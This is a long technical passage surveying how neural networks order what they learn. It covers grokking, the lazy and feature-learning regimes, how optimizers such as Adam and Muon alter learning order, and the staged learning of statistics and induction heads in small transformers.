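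The amount of data determines whether a network can fit the training set well before it generalizes. The fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs only about D. Between these two sizes, the network can fit the training set in the lazy regime without generalizing and still find the right features later. With much more data, the training loss and the error on new data fall together, so there is no delay.

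In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with individual eigenvectors of the initial kernel on the training inputs, ranked from largest to smallest eigenvalue. The network generalized immediately on the first eigenvector, after a delay on the seventieth, and never on the hundredth. So the initial kernel helped predict whether and when the network would generalize, even when the network eventually left the lazy regime.

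Reducing the output scale α, which makes a network learn features more strongly, shortened the delay or removed it. This also worked for handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW, a variant of Adam. Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. But Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay in two-layer networks trained on polynomial regression and modular arithmetic, and the weights grew during training.

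Later work keeps the main idea and refines it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor start in the lazy regime and says that shrinking the starting weights relative to the target can prevent it. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is still unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay or is only correlated with it.

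Grokking makes it harder to choose a theory of learning order for a given network. In the quadratic example, the kernel's ranking correctly predicts what the network fits first, but the parts that generalize come from features the initial kernel lacks. A complete prediction would also include when the network switches to those features, but Kumar and colleagues don't have a precise theory of that timing.

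### Repeated data and network width

Whether feature learning improves a network also depends on the data and the architecture. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained with repeated passes over a fixed training set. On standard image data sets, fully connected networks that learned features made more errors on new images than lazy ones did.

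Their explanation is that feature learning makes the network rely on a small number of neurons. This helps when the target depends on a few input directions, as in the staircase functions, but it produces a less smooth function when the target changes gradually in all directions. For very smooth targets on a sphere in d dimensions, they derive that the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−2−2/(d−1)) for a lazy network and n^(−1−3/(d−1)) for a feature-learning network. With d = 10, doubling the data divides the lazy network's error by about 4.7 and the feature-learning network's error by about 2.5.

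The 2024 sweep found no such disadvantage on fresh data, even for fully connected networks, if training lasted long enough. With a fixed training set, many functions fit all the examples, and training leads to different ones in the two regimes. Fresh data rules out most of these functions. It also removes the long delay of grokking and the memorization stage of diffusion models, which both depend on repeated examples. A learning order measured on repeated data may therefore include stages that a model trained in a single pass never goes through.

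Among sufficiently wide networks, width has little effect on training as long as the scaling of the weights preserves feature learning. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, such networks had the same loss curves throughout training and agreed on individual test images. In their sweep, Atanasov and colleagues also found that networks of different widths agreed more closely at large γ than in the lazy regime. Theories of infinitely wide networks that learn features may therefore describe networks of practical size on such tasks.

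In the 2023 experiments, the differences between networks of different widths grew as training continued, both on ImageNet (a much larger image collection) and in language modelling. Part of the difference came from the random starting weights, and averaging the predictions of several networks removed that part. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. A learning order measured in a narrow language model is therefore more likely to hold in a wide one early in training than late.

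## How Adam, Muon and large step sizes change the order

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. A strong component of a task produces larger gradients than a weak one, so the network learns it sooner, and most of the predicted orders depend on this difference in gradient size. But large models are mostly trained with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Both optimizers rescale the gradient before each step, which can shrink the differences between components or reverse the order in which they are learned.

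### Four ways to use a gradient

Let G be the matrix of gradients for one weight matrix and η the learning rate.

- **Gradient descent** subtracts ηG from the weights. When G comes from a random batch of examples, the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).
- **Sign descent** subtracts η·sign(G), so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η.
- **Adam** keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and subtracts ηm/√v. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.)
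- **Muon** averages G over recent steps and splits the result into singular directions, USVᵀ. It then subtracts ηUVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. To save time, it approximates this step with a few matrix multiplications. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, which omits both the averaging and the approximation.

Adam's first step is the same as that of sign descent. If a weight's gradient stays constant, m/√v remains 1 or −1, so a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves as fast as one with a gradient of 1.

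Rescaling the gradient can change the order in which components are learned only if it treats them separately. Normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length, speeds up training when gradients are small, but each component keeps the same share of the step. In a linear simulation in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025), it followed the same path as ordinary gradient descent, only faster.

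### Linear networks under Muon

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath compare gradient descent with simplified Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, using a theorem they credit to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues. In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and tiny aligned starting weights, the time gradient flow takes to learn a mode of strength s is proportional to 1/s. If the network has two modes, with s = 4 and s = 1, the strong mode takes a quarter as long as the weak one.

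Under spectral gradient descent, the weights for every unfinished mode grow at the same constant speed. In suitable units, each layer's weight equals t at time t, so the mode has strength t². Both modes reach strength 1 at time 1, which completes the weak mode, and the strong one keeps growing until time 2. Completion time is therefore proportional to √s. The initial plateau also disappears, because the speed doesn't depend on the weights' size.

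For unequal input variances and L layers, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found that spectral gradient descent completes a feature at time (s/λ)^(1/L), so features with smaller target weights s/λ finish first. In the earlier example, features A and B had target weights of 1 and 4, so spectral gradient descent completes A at time 1 and B at time 2 in the two-layer network. The lazy network also learned A first, while the two-layer network under gradient flow learned B first. The match with the lazy network is a coincidence, since lowering A's variance to 0.1 while keeping its target weight would reverse the lazy order but not the spectral one.

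Under spectral gradient descent, extra layers bring the modes' completion times closer together. For target weights of 4 and 1, the ratio of completion times is 4 with one layer, 2 with two and 1.4 with four. Under gradient flow from small weights, extra layers instead lengthen the plateaus.

The weak component doesn't always finish first. For linear attention with long input sequences, Dragutinović and colleagues derive how long a component with variance λ takes to learn. The time is proportional to 1/λ² under gradient flow, if all heads start at the same size, and to λ^(−1/3) under spectral gradient flow. A component with four times the variance therefore finishes 16 times as fast under gradient flow, but only 1.6 times as fast under spectral gradient flow. In a simulation with 20 heads and two components, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while spectral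 gradient descent activated all 20.

These derivations assume that the starting weights already line up with the task's modes. Gradient descent soon aligns small random weights with the modes, but spectral gradient descent doesn't, because it grows all directions equally. Simulations from small random weights still showed the predicted simultaneous learning, although the proof covers only starting weights that are already aligned.

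### Why Adam is harder to predict

Adam rescales individual weights rather than singular directions, so its learning order can depend on the coordinates that describe the data. A single-layer linear network trained by sign descent shows why. Let the inputs be whitened and the target matrix be

[2.5 1.5]
[1.5 2.5].

This matrix has a mode of strength 4, which links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs, and a mode of strength 1, which links their differences. Under sign descent from zero, all four entries grow at the same speed. They are equal until time 1.5, so only the strong mode grows. The off-diagonal entries then stop, the weak mode begins to grow, and both modes finish at time 2.5.

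If we describe the same inputs and outputs by their normalized sums and differences, the target matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Sign descent then grows both modes from the start, completing the weak one at time 1 and the strong one at time 4. This change of coordinates doesn't affect gradient descent or spectral gradient descent, but it reverses the order in which sign descent learns the modes, measured by when each reaches half of its target.

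The strengths of the modes are therefore not enough to predict the order in which Adam learns them. Dragutinović and colleagues note that sign descent and spectral gradient descent behave identically when each mode has its own weights, as in a diagonal linear network. In general, Adam's updates might not stay aligned with the modes. In a three-class simulation, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found that Adam and sign descent learned the modes more evenly than gradient descent, but took some time to align with the modes.

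The order in which Adam learns also depends on the batch size, because random batches make the gradient noisy. Suppose one weight receives a gradient h in every batch, and another receives h in one batch out of a hundred and zero in the rest. The second weight's average gradient is h/100, so gradient descent moves it a hundredth as fast as the first. The root mean square of its gradient is h/10, so Adam moves it about a tenth as fast. Sign descent on the full data set would move both at the same speed.

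### Rare classes and rare tokens

Components often differ in strength because they differ in frequency. In the linear model of Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, each class forms a cluster of inputs and corresponds to one mode. If the cluster centres have length 1, a class with frequency p has s = p and λ = p + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. With frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20% and σ² = 0.125, a single-layer network under gradient flow learns the most common class 1.9 times as fast as the rarest. Spectral gradient descent grows all three at the same speed, so it finishes learning the rarest class first, at time 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the most common.

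If the smallest class is rare enough, spectral gradient flow provably has a lower loss on that class than ordinary gradient flow at every moment until spectral gradient flow has fitted it. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so this advantage matters only if training stops early.

The same pattern appeared in image classifiers. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 250 in each of the other five. After one pass through the data, Muon classified about 20% of the rare-class test images correctly. Normalized gradient descent and sign descent, both with momentum (a running average of gradients), scored below 10%. But when the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, Adam did best on the rare classes, so the optimizer's effect also depends on what the network has already learned.

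In language data, a few tokens (words or pieces of words) are very common and a great many are rare. Kunstner and colleagues (2024) traced much of Adam's advantage over SGD on such data to this imbalance. SGD learns rare tokens slowly, which matters when they together make up a large part of the data, while Adam's progress depends less on how common a token is.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues tested rare tokens directly by training a four-layer transformer on 500 short children's stories. They compared its performance on the less frequent half of the vocabulary with its performance on the most frequent fifth. The gap was large with SGD and smaller with Muon, and the model learned both groups faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam. The model was tiny and was trained on the same stories 100 times, so the experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

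Deep linear networks learn broad categories before fine ones under gradient descent, but this order can also change with the optimizer. When trained with gradient descent, a two-layer linear model of 12 plants and animals learned to separate plants from animals well before it learned finer groups. With Muon, it learned the broad and fine distinctions at similar rates.

### Does learning simple features first help or hurt?

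A network that learns the simplest feature first may rely on it even when it is spurious. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that Adam reduces this risk. Their theory uses a two-layer ReLU network and two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The best boundary bends around the left cluster, though a straight vertical line is nearly as good.

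Under conditions on the clusters' positions and spread, gradient flow provably turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, so the decision boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent, the neurons that push the output towards the right-hand class move along diagonals instead, and the boundary bends. The vertical part of their gradient is smaller than the horizontal part but not zero, and sign descent takes equal steps in both directions.

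The theorems assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss whose gradient never shrinks as the network improves. They describe the directions neurons eventually point in, not the order in which the network learns features. In this task, Adam's test accuracy with 5,000 examples was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. Training on batches of 50 made Adam's boundary straighter, as one would expect from Adam's dependence on gradient noise.

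The differences were larger on some of the six benchmark data sets in the same paper. Most of the scores below are for the worst-performing group, which usually consists of examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

| Data set | Misleading cue | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (car or truck) | Handwritten digit above the photo | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 72.0% | 73.4% |
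| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (relation of two sentences) | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% |
| Boolean functions (overall accuracy) | One input bit | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also about 11 points lower than Adam's, so part of the gap may come from worse training in general. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tried only one SGD learning rate on the two language data sets.

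The Boolean task is the most informative about learning order. Its reliable feature was an eight-step staircase function, converted to a yes-or-no answer, and its misleading feature was a single bit that was correct 90% of the time. Networks trained with either optimizer learned the misleading bit early. Its influence soon faded with Adam, as the network learned the staircase, but persisted with SGD. In this task, Adam changed how long the bit's influence lasted but not which feature the network learned first.

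Dragutinović and colleagues reach a different conclusion about spurious features. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, in a different position for each of the ten labels, so both the digit's shape and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network on these images with cross-entropy loss, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits where the pixel indicated the wrong label.

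The SGD network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did. At the end of training, on images where the two features conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training ten times longer, for 100 passes, didn't make the SGD network switch to the pixel. In the appendix, Adam also did worse than SGD on the digit-only images.

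SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits alone when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel and the test images contained a conflicting one.

The linear theory can explain why brightness affects SGD more. For an isolated cue of brightness c, the correlation s is proportional to c and the variance to c², so the target weight is proportional to 1/c. In a two-layer network, learning time is then proportional to 1/c under gradient flow and to 1/√c under spectral gradient descent. Doubling the brightness halves the first time but reduces the second by only 29%. (The pixel and digit are correlated in the actual data, so this is only a rough guide.)

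Simplicity bias under SGD therefore helps when the reliable feature is stronger and hurts when the cue is stronger. This reconciles most of the results. In a version of MNIST where background colour agreed with the label 99% of the time, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found that the directions of greatest input variance represented colour, while shape appeared in directions with less variance. Muon did better than the versions of gradient descent and sign descent they tested when colour and shape conflicted. They measured the cue's dominance from the images rather than inferring it from what the network learned.

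The linear theory predicts that SGD and Muon eventually reach the same solution, but in the pixel experiment they ended with opposite preferences. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the networks' behaviour with assumed growth curves for the two features, and the shapes matched well. Because they didn't calculate those curves from the images in advance, the match supports their account of how the features emerge but doesn't test a timing prediction.

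### When separate solutions grow together

Learning one component at a time can also help a network find a solution that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had seven input sources, seven output destinations and one shared hidden layer. Each source used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, but every destination required the same mapping from these numbers to output vectors. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 source–destination pairs.

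Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also answered the other 35 pairs correctly, and its hidden layer had an effective rank of about four, the minimum for the task. The spectral network mostly failed on unseen pairs and had a higher-rank hidden layer. Under SGD, a shared solution receives gradients from every pair that uses it, so it grows faster than separate solutions. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by making all singular directions grow equally.

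They then trained a two-layer transformer with two ordinary softmax heads per layer to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on a skip of −2. The SGD model did almost as well on this skip as on skip 2, but the Muon model did poorly. The Adam and AdamW models also failed.

This result depends on an unusual setup, a transformer trained with squared loss and without feed-forward layers or layer normalization. With cross-entropy, SGD no longer generalized to the unseen skip, and its loss eventually exploded. Adding layer normalization, adding feed-forward layers or making the heads smaller also removed SGD's advantage. Standard language models use cross-entropy, normalization and feed-forward layers, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find better shared solutions in them.

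Muon also failed with a single head per layer, so dividing the task between heads can't be the whole explanation. Showing Muon the skips one at a time didn't help. But AdamW generalized better when Dragutinović and colleagues let the heads start learning one after another, although success depended strongly on the learning rate. This result is better evidence than the optimizer comparison that the order in which heads learn matters, because the intervention changes the order without changing the optimizer.

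### The optimizer alone doesn't determine what is learned

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared momentum SGD, Adam and Muon on networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. In one task, the label was the product of two signs, and the example's type determined which two. The three types made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and most of the 3,124 inputs were noise.

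Muon scored 67.6% on the rarest type, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam. The linear theory predicts that Muon will have an advantage on rare components, but frequency alone can't explain this gap. When Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights on the background noise at their starting values, without changing the frequencies, Muon's score rose to 84.4%, SGD's to 84.9% and Adam's to 88.6%, so Muon lost its lead. The original result therefore also depended on how much the networks could adapt to noise.

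Another of their tasks contradicts the cue-strength explanation, which predicts that a dominant cue hurts SGD more than Muon. The label was the majority of 17 weak signs, and a single stronger cue agreed with it about 90% of the time in training. When the cue was wrong, accuracy was only 24.7% with Muon, compared with 35.7% with SGD and 38.3% with Adam. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no label has only one direction of linear correlation with the inputs, which combines the cue with all 17 signs, so Muon would have no separate weak mode to speed up. Zhang and Liu didn't test this.

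They also trained networks on isolated monomials with a large leap, which are products of k signs with no simpler term to guide learning, for k from 1 to 20. All three optimizers did well up to k = 8 and were close to chance from k = 13 onward. At k = 10, SGD reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. Muon's best learning rate was the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might improve its score.

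Changing the optimizer therefore shifted the point where learning began to fail by only a few steps in k. This fits the noise argument behind the leap results, since rescaling a gradient doesn't help when its useful part is smaller than its random part. But the signal in each sign also became weaker as k increased, and each k had its own training run, so this isn't a clean test of leap or of learning order within one network.

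### Large steps

A two-weight linear network shows how larger steps depart from gradient flow. If both weights equal w, a step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 + η(s − w²). With η = 0.3, a small weight grows by a factor of 2.2 per step when s = 4 and by 1.3 when s = 1. The weaker mode (s = 1) still emerges second, but it takes about three times as many steps as the stronger one, instead of the four times that gradient flow predicts.

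The strong mode then fails to settle at its target strength of 4. Near the solution, each step multiplies a small error by 1 − 2ηs. This factor is −1.4 for the strong mode, so the error changes sign and grows with each step, until the mode's strength alternates between about 2.1 and 5.2. The factor is 0.4 for the weak mode, which converges normally.

In general, gradient descent is stable when the loss's greatest curvature, called its sharpness, stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training often raises the sharpness to this limit and then keeps it there. The loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. Real networks can reduce their sharpness by moving to a flatter region, whereas every solution of the two-weight network has a sharpness of at least 2s.

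*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) replaces gradient flow with a smooth equation for the average path through these oscillations. The equation includes their average effect, which steers training towards lower sharpness. It can closely follow the path of real training, but it doesn't by itself divide a task into components or rank them. If strong features cause most of the sharpness, steering towards lower sharpness could slow their growth relative to weaker ones, but showing this would need a separate analysis.

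Spectral gradient descent has its own problem with finite steps because it takes a full-sized step in a mode even when only a tiny error remains. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the mode then bounced around its target, and adding momentum didn't stop this. Their linear networks still converged to the right solution, but the researchers suggest that Muon may be less robust at high learning rates in more complicated networks.

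### Predicting the order for each optimizer

A corrected theory for linear networks trained with Muon replaces the correlation s with the target weight s/λ. It closely predicted how Muon learned each mode in a single-layer simulation with random starting weights and a finite data set. In a two-layer network, the corrected and classical theories predict opposite learning orders for features A and B, so they are easy to distinguish.

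Adam probably has no equally simple rule, because the order in which it learns depends on the coordinates and the gradient noise as well as the modes. Researchers can instead measure the effective kernel during training, as Ainslie and colleagues did, but forecasting the whole order would also require predicting how that kernel and Adam's running averages change.

Predictions for models trained with Muon usually need both theories, because Muon applies only to weight matrices. Adam or AdamW typically updates the remaining parameters, often with a different learning rate. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, for example, the rate for the Muon weights was 80 times the rate for the others. A timing prediction for such a network would have to include the relative speed of the two groups of parameters, which the linear theory of Muon leaves out.

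## Small transformers and data with known statistics

If researchers generate the data themselves, or alter real data so that only certain statistics remain, they can calculate how a network that had learned only part of the structure would behave. They can then compare real networks with this calculation throughout training to find out which part the networks learn at each stage.

### Linear regression from examples in the input

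An attention head multiplies the input at each position by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. Attention allows a transformer to do in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

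Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained a single layer of linear attention to do linear regression. Each sequence lists pairs (x, y) with y = w·x and ends with an x whose y the network must predict. Every sequence has its own random w, so the network can't memorize w and must estimate it from the pairs. The inputs vary along D independent directions with variances λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_D. Training used gradient descent on the squared error, starting from small weights.

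The prediction depends on the pairs only through β, the average of y times x. In the simplest version with separate keys and queries, it is

ŷ = sum over heads of v(β·k)(q·x),

where x is the final input and v, k and q are a head's value, key and query weights. Many theoretical papers merge the key and query matrices into a single trained matrix U, so that each head contributes v·βᵀUx. With enough heads, both versions end training with approximately the same solution, ordinary least-squares regression, but they reach it differently.

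The merged version multiplies two trained quantities, so it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of entries of β and x. That network has one output, so it has one direction to learn, and its loss falls in a single drop. The separate version multiplies three trained quantities, each head can handle only one direction, and the loss falls in D drops.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues also derived that these drops occur in order of decreasing variance, which matches the ranking that Kunin and colleagues found. At each drop, one head learns a direction and the loss falls by roughly that direction's variance λ. The plateau before the drop lasts about 1/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is the head's value weight at the start of the plateau.

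Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this with four heads and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The heads aligned with the four directions in descending order of variance, and the loss plateaued at the predicted levels. For long sequences, these levels are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each equal to the total variance not yet learned. Because they compared the key weights with the directions themselves, the test confirms the order in which the directions are learned, as well as the learning in stages.

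After m drops, the network performs principal component regression, a known statistical method that projects the final input onto only the m directions of largest variance. If training stopped on the third plateau, the network would do regression correctly in two directions and ignore the other two.

The timing is harder to forecast. A one-variable equation closely reproduced the growth of each head, but it requires v₀, which depends on the random starting weights and on everything that happened earlier in training. The later drops therefore varied more between runs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved which stationary points exist (16 for four directions, of which training visits five), but their derivation isn't fully rigorous because they chose an approximate form for the weights partly from simulations.

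### What remains with softmax and larger heads

With ordinary softmax attention, the merged version still had one drop in loss and the separate version still had several, although the plateaus became periods of slow progress. The evidence for softmax is only loss curves, so it supports learning in stages but not the ranking. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses softmax attention directly, but makes the gradient flow tractable by assuming that the weights have a special decomposable form.

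The steps also fade when each head has several key–query pairs, as heads in practical transformers do. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, the other pairs get larger gradients and learn their directions with little or no delay. In a task with eight directions and four pairs per head, the loss had clear plateaus only at the start and after the fourth direction was learned. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and when the weights were large enough, the loss fell along the exponential curve typical of lazy training.

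The optimizer also affects the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* found that spectral gradient descent trains all the heads at once. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows that SAM, an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, learns the directions more evenly than gradient descent does.

A theory that merges the keys and queries could therefore miss the stages of learning altogether, and newer work such as *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still merges them. However, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found similar training dynamics with merged and separate weights, so the contrast doesn't appear under all conditions.

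The order in which directions are learned can't distinguish the rich theory from the lazy one on this task, because both predict the same order. For long sequences, the feature that matters for a direction of variance λ has correlation λ² with the target and variance λ³. A network with small initial weights therefore learns the directions in order of λ², and a lazy network would learn them in order of λ³. The orders could differ if the entries of w had unequal variances ω, because the two quantities would become ωλ² and ωλ³. For example, a network in the rich regime would learn a direction with λ = 0.5 and ω = 6 before one with λ = 1 and ω = 1, and a lazy network would learn them in the opposite order. Zhang, Singh and colleagues didn't run this variant.

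A variant of the task reused one fixed w in some of the sequences. The network then learned partly by memorizing that w, and the more often it appeared, the lower the training loss was after the first drop. Several weights that stay at zero in the original task become nonzero in this variant, so the derivation no longer applies. Memorization and in-context learning presumably both reduce loss on text, so the pure regression task leaves out an interaction between them that could change the learning order.

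### Copies that keep only simple statistics

Nobody knows the full structure of photographs or text, but their simpler statistics are easy to measure. For images, the first-order statistics are the average value of each pixel. The second-order statistics, or covariances, describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at once. Sampling from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as a class of images produces images that look like coloured noise, because they lack the higher-order structure of that class.

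Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) used such copies to study image classifiers in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained 18-layer ResNets with the same starting weights on CIFAR-10 and on three copies of it, and tested them all on real CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on the Gaussian copy was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with more realistic images from a generative adversarial network, and about 2,000 with images from a diffusion model.

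The Gaussian phase lasts only about fifty steps of 128 images each, which cover about an eighth of the training set. The same sequence appeared in a two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated at the start, so it doesn't require small or random initial weights.

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order only for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then change direction as they come to depend on the covariances within each class and, finally, on fourth-order statistics. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the function it computes never becomes more complex, but more of the data's structure determines where the line goes. For deep networks, the order is a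 conjecture supported by the experiments.

Equal accuracy on real images doesn't prove that two networks rely on the same statistics. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore reversed the design, training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they gave images of one class the means and covariances of another while changing them as little as possible. An altered truck image might still look like a truck to a person but share these statistics with bird images. After 1,024 steps, a ConvNeXt network (a modern convolutional design) assigned over 40% of the altered images to the class that had supplied the statistics, compared with 10% for random guessing, but it lost this tendency later in training.

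In a second test, Belrose and colleagues removed all higher-order structure. Accuracy on images with independently sampled pixels peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on Gaussian images with the right covariances. Early in training, some networks did better on the images with independent pixels than on real images. Network size made little difference.

These networks were trained with AdamW, and others trained using SGD with momentum showed the same pattern. This is some of the best evidence that a coarse learning order stays the same when the optimizer changes. It is not evidence about timing, because the learning rate in the AdamW runs rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps and was still rising at the peak, at step 1,024.

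A follow-up, *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), trained a U-Net to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on real test images as on Gaussian samples with matching means and covariances. Another follow-up, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), made the class means and covariances uninformative before training, so that a classifier had to use higher-order statistics. This sometimes backfired, because equalizing the covariances can add information about the label to the higher-order statistics, and networks learned to use that information after many passes through the data.

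### Higher-order interactions in text

For text, the frequencies of short token sequences serve as low-order statistics, and Belrose and colleagues proved that the two are mathematically equivalent. But counting every combination of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 is impossible. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) solved this by training restricted transformers to generate the copies. These transformers have attention weights that don't depend on the input, and they square the activations between layers. A model with n layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so models with two, four and six layers gave copies with interactions of up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

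They then used SGD to train a standard four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in short children's stories, and tested it on the copies. Its loss was the same on all of them until about step 6,000. It stopped improving on the 3-token copy after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-token copy after about 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token copy at step 100,000.

A two-layer GPT-style model trained with AdamW to predict the next word gave a similar result. It stopped improving on the low-order copies within 500 training steps but continued to improve on the higher-order ones. Its loss fell smoothly, so a network can learn in stages that its loss curve doesn't show. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling method may leave traces of the original text in the copies.

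Rende and colleagues got a cleaner result on artificial data. They generated sequences from a rule that combined four tokens at a time, and trained a three-layer version of their restricted model on them with SGD. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, then at the lowest possible with three, before it reached the optimum. The layers changed in order from last to first. The last layer has a direct path from the input, whereas an earlier layer's gradient is zero while the weights after it are zero.

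The four-token rule must have left some correlations between pairs and triples of tokens, because those pauses would have been impossible without them. In this respect the data are more like a staircase target than an isolated monomial. The gradient calculation covers a much simpler case, with single numbers as tokens and squared loss, and doesn't estimate how long each stage lasts.

### Circuits that copy earlier patterns

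A transformer can often predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and using what followed it. The circuit that does this, called an induction head, needs two layers. In the first, each position attends to the token before it. In the second, the current position attends to earlier positions whose preceding token matches the current token.

Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from their own random Markov chain with two or three possible symbols. In such a chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so the right strategy is to count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. At first, the transformers predicted all symbols with equal probability. They then predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence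 so far, and the loss stayed almost flat for a long time. Finally, they switched quickly to the right strategy. Edelman and colleagues identified these stages directly by measuring the distance between the network's predictions and those of each strategy.

When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer trained with Adam went through four stages. It first predicted every symbol with equal probability, then learned the statistics of single symbols, then pairs, then triples. So the order from simple to complex appeared when cross-entropy, softmax attention and Adam were used together, although the network was tiny.

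Learning to count single symbols seems to delay the next stage. When Edelman and colleagues changed the Markov chains so that single-symbol counts were useless, transformers trained on them learned the final strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In a staircase target, by contrast, learning the simpler terms helps the network learn the more complex ones.

The speed-up may have a second cause, because the change can also make pairs of symbols more informative. For two symbols, let μ be the probability that A follows A, plus the probability that B follows B, minus one. The further μ is from zero, the better the current symbol predicts the next. If both probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly at random, the average of μ² is 1/6. Requiring them to be equal makes single-symbol counts useless and raises this average to 1/3.

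Edelman and colleagues explain the delay with a minimal model that has one set of weights for each layer. They trained it with SGD from constant starting weights. The first step moves the second layer towards the right solution but moves the first layer wrongly towards attending to the current position. The first layer starts to move towards attending one position back only at the second step, once the second layer has begun to match symbols. If the second layer changes slowly, the model counts single symbols in the meantime. But in simulation the minimal model spent little or no time at that stage, so it doesn't fully explain the transformer's long plateau.

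A more unusual prediction of the model did hold in the transformer. Before the first layer learns to attend one position back, it should also give extra weight to positions three, five or any other odd number of steps back. Roughly, this is because symbols j steps apart have a correlation proportional to μʲ, and their usefulness for predicting the next symbol depends on the average of μʲ⁺¹. That average is zero for even j because μ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Edelman and colleagues found this odd–even pattern in transformers that encode relative positions. We wouldn't expect it from a general preference for simple solutions, so it is stronger evidence for their mechanism than the order of the stages is.

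Attention patterns also form late in other derivations. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), a one-layer model starts from zero weights and must recall a token from its context despite noise. Its feed-forward weights learn the general association with the noise token while attention is still almost uniform. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that when training starts from small weights, the key and query weights stay near zero throughout the first stage because their gradient is zero to leading order.

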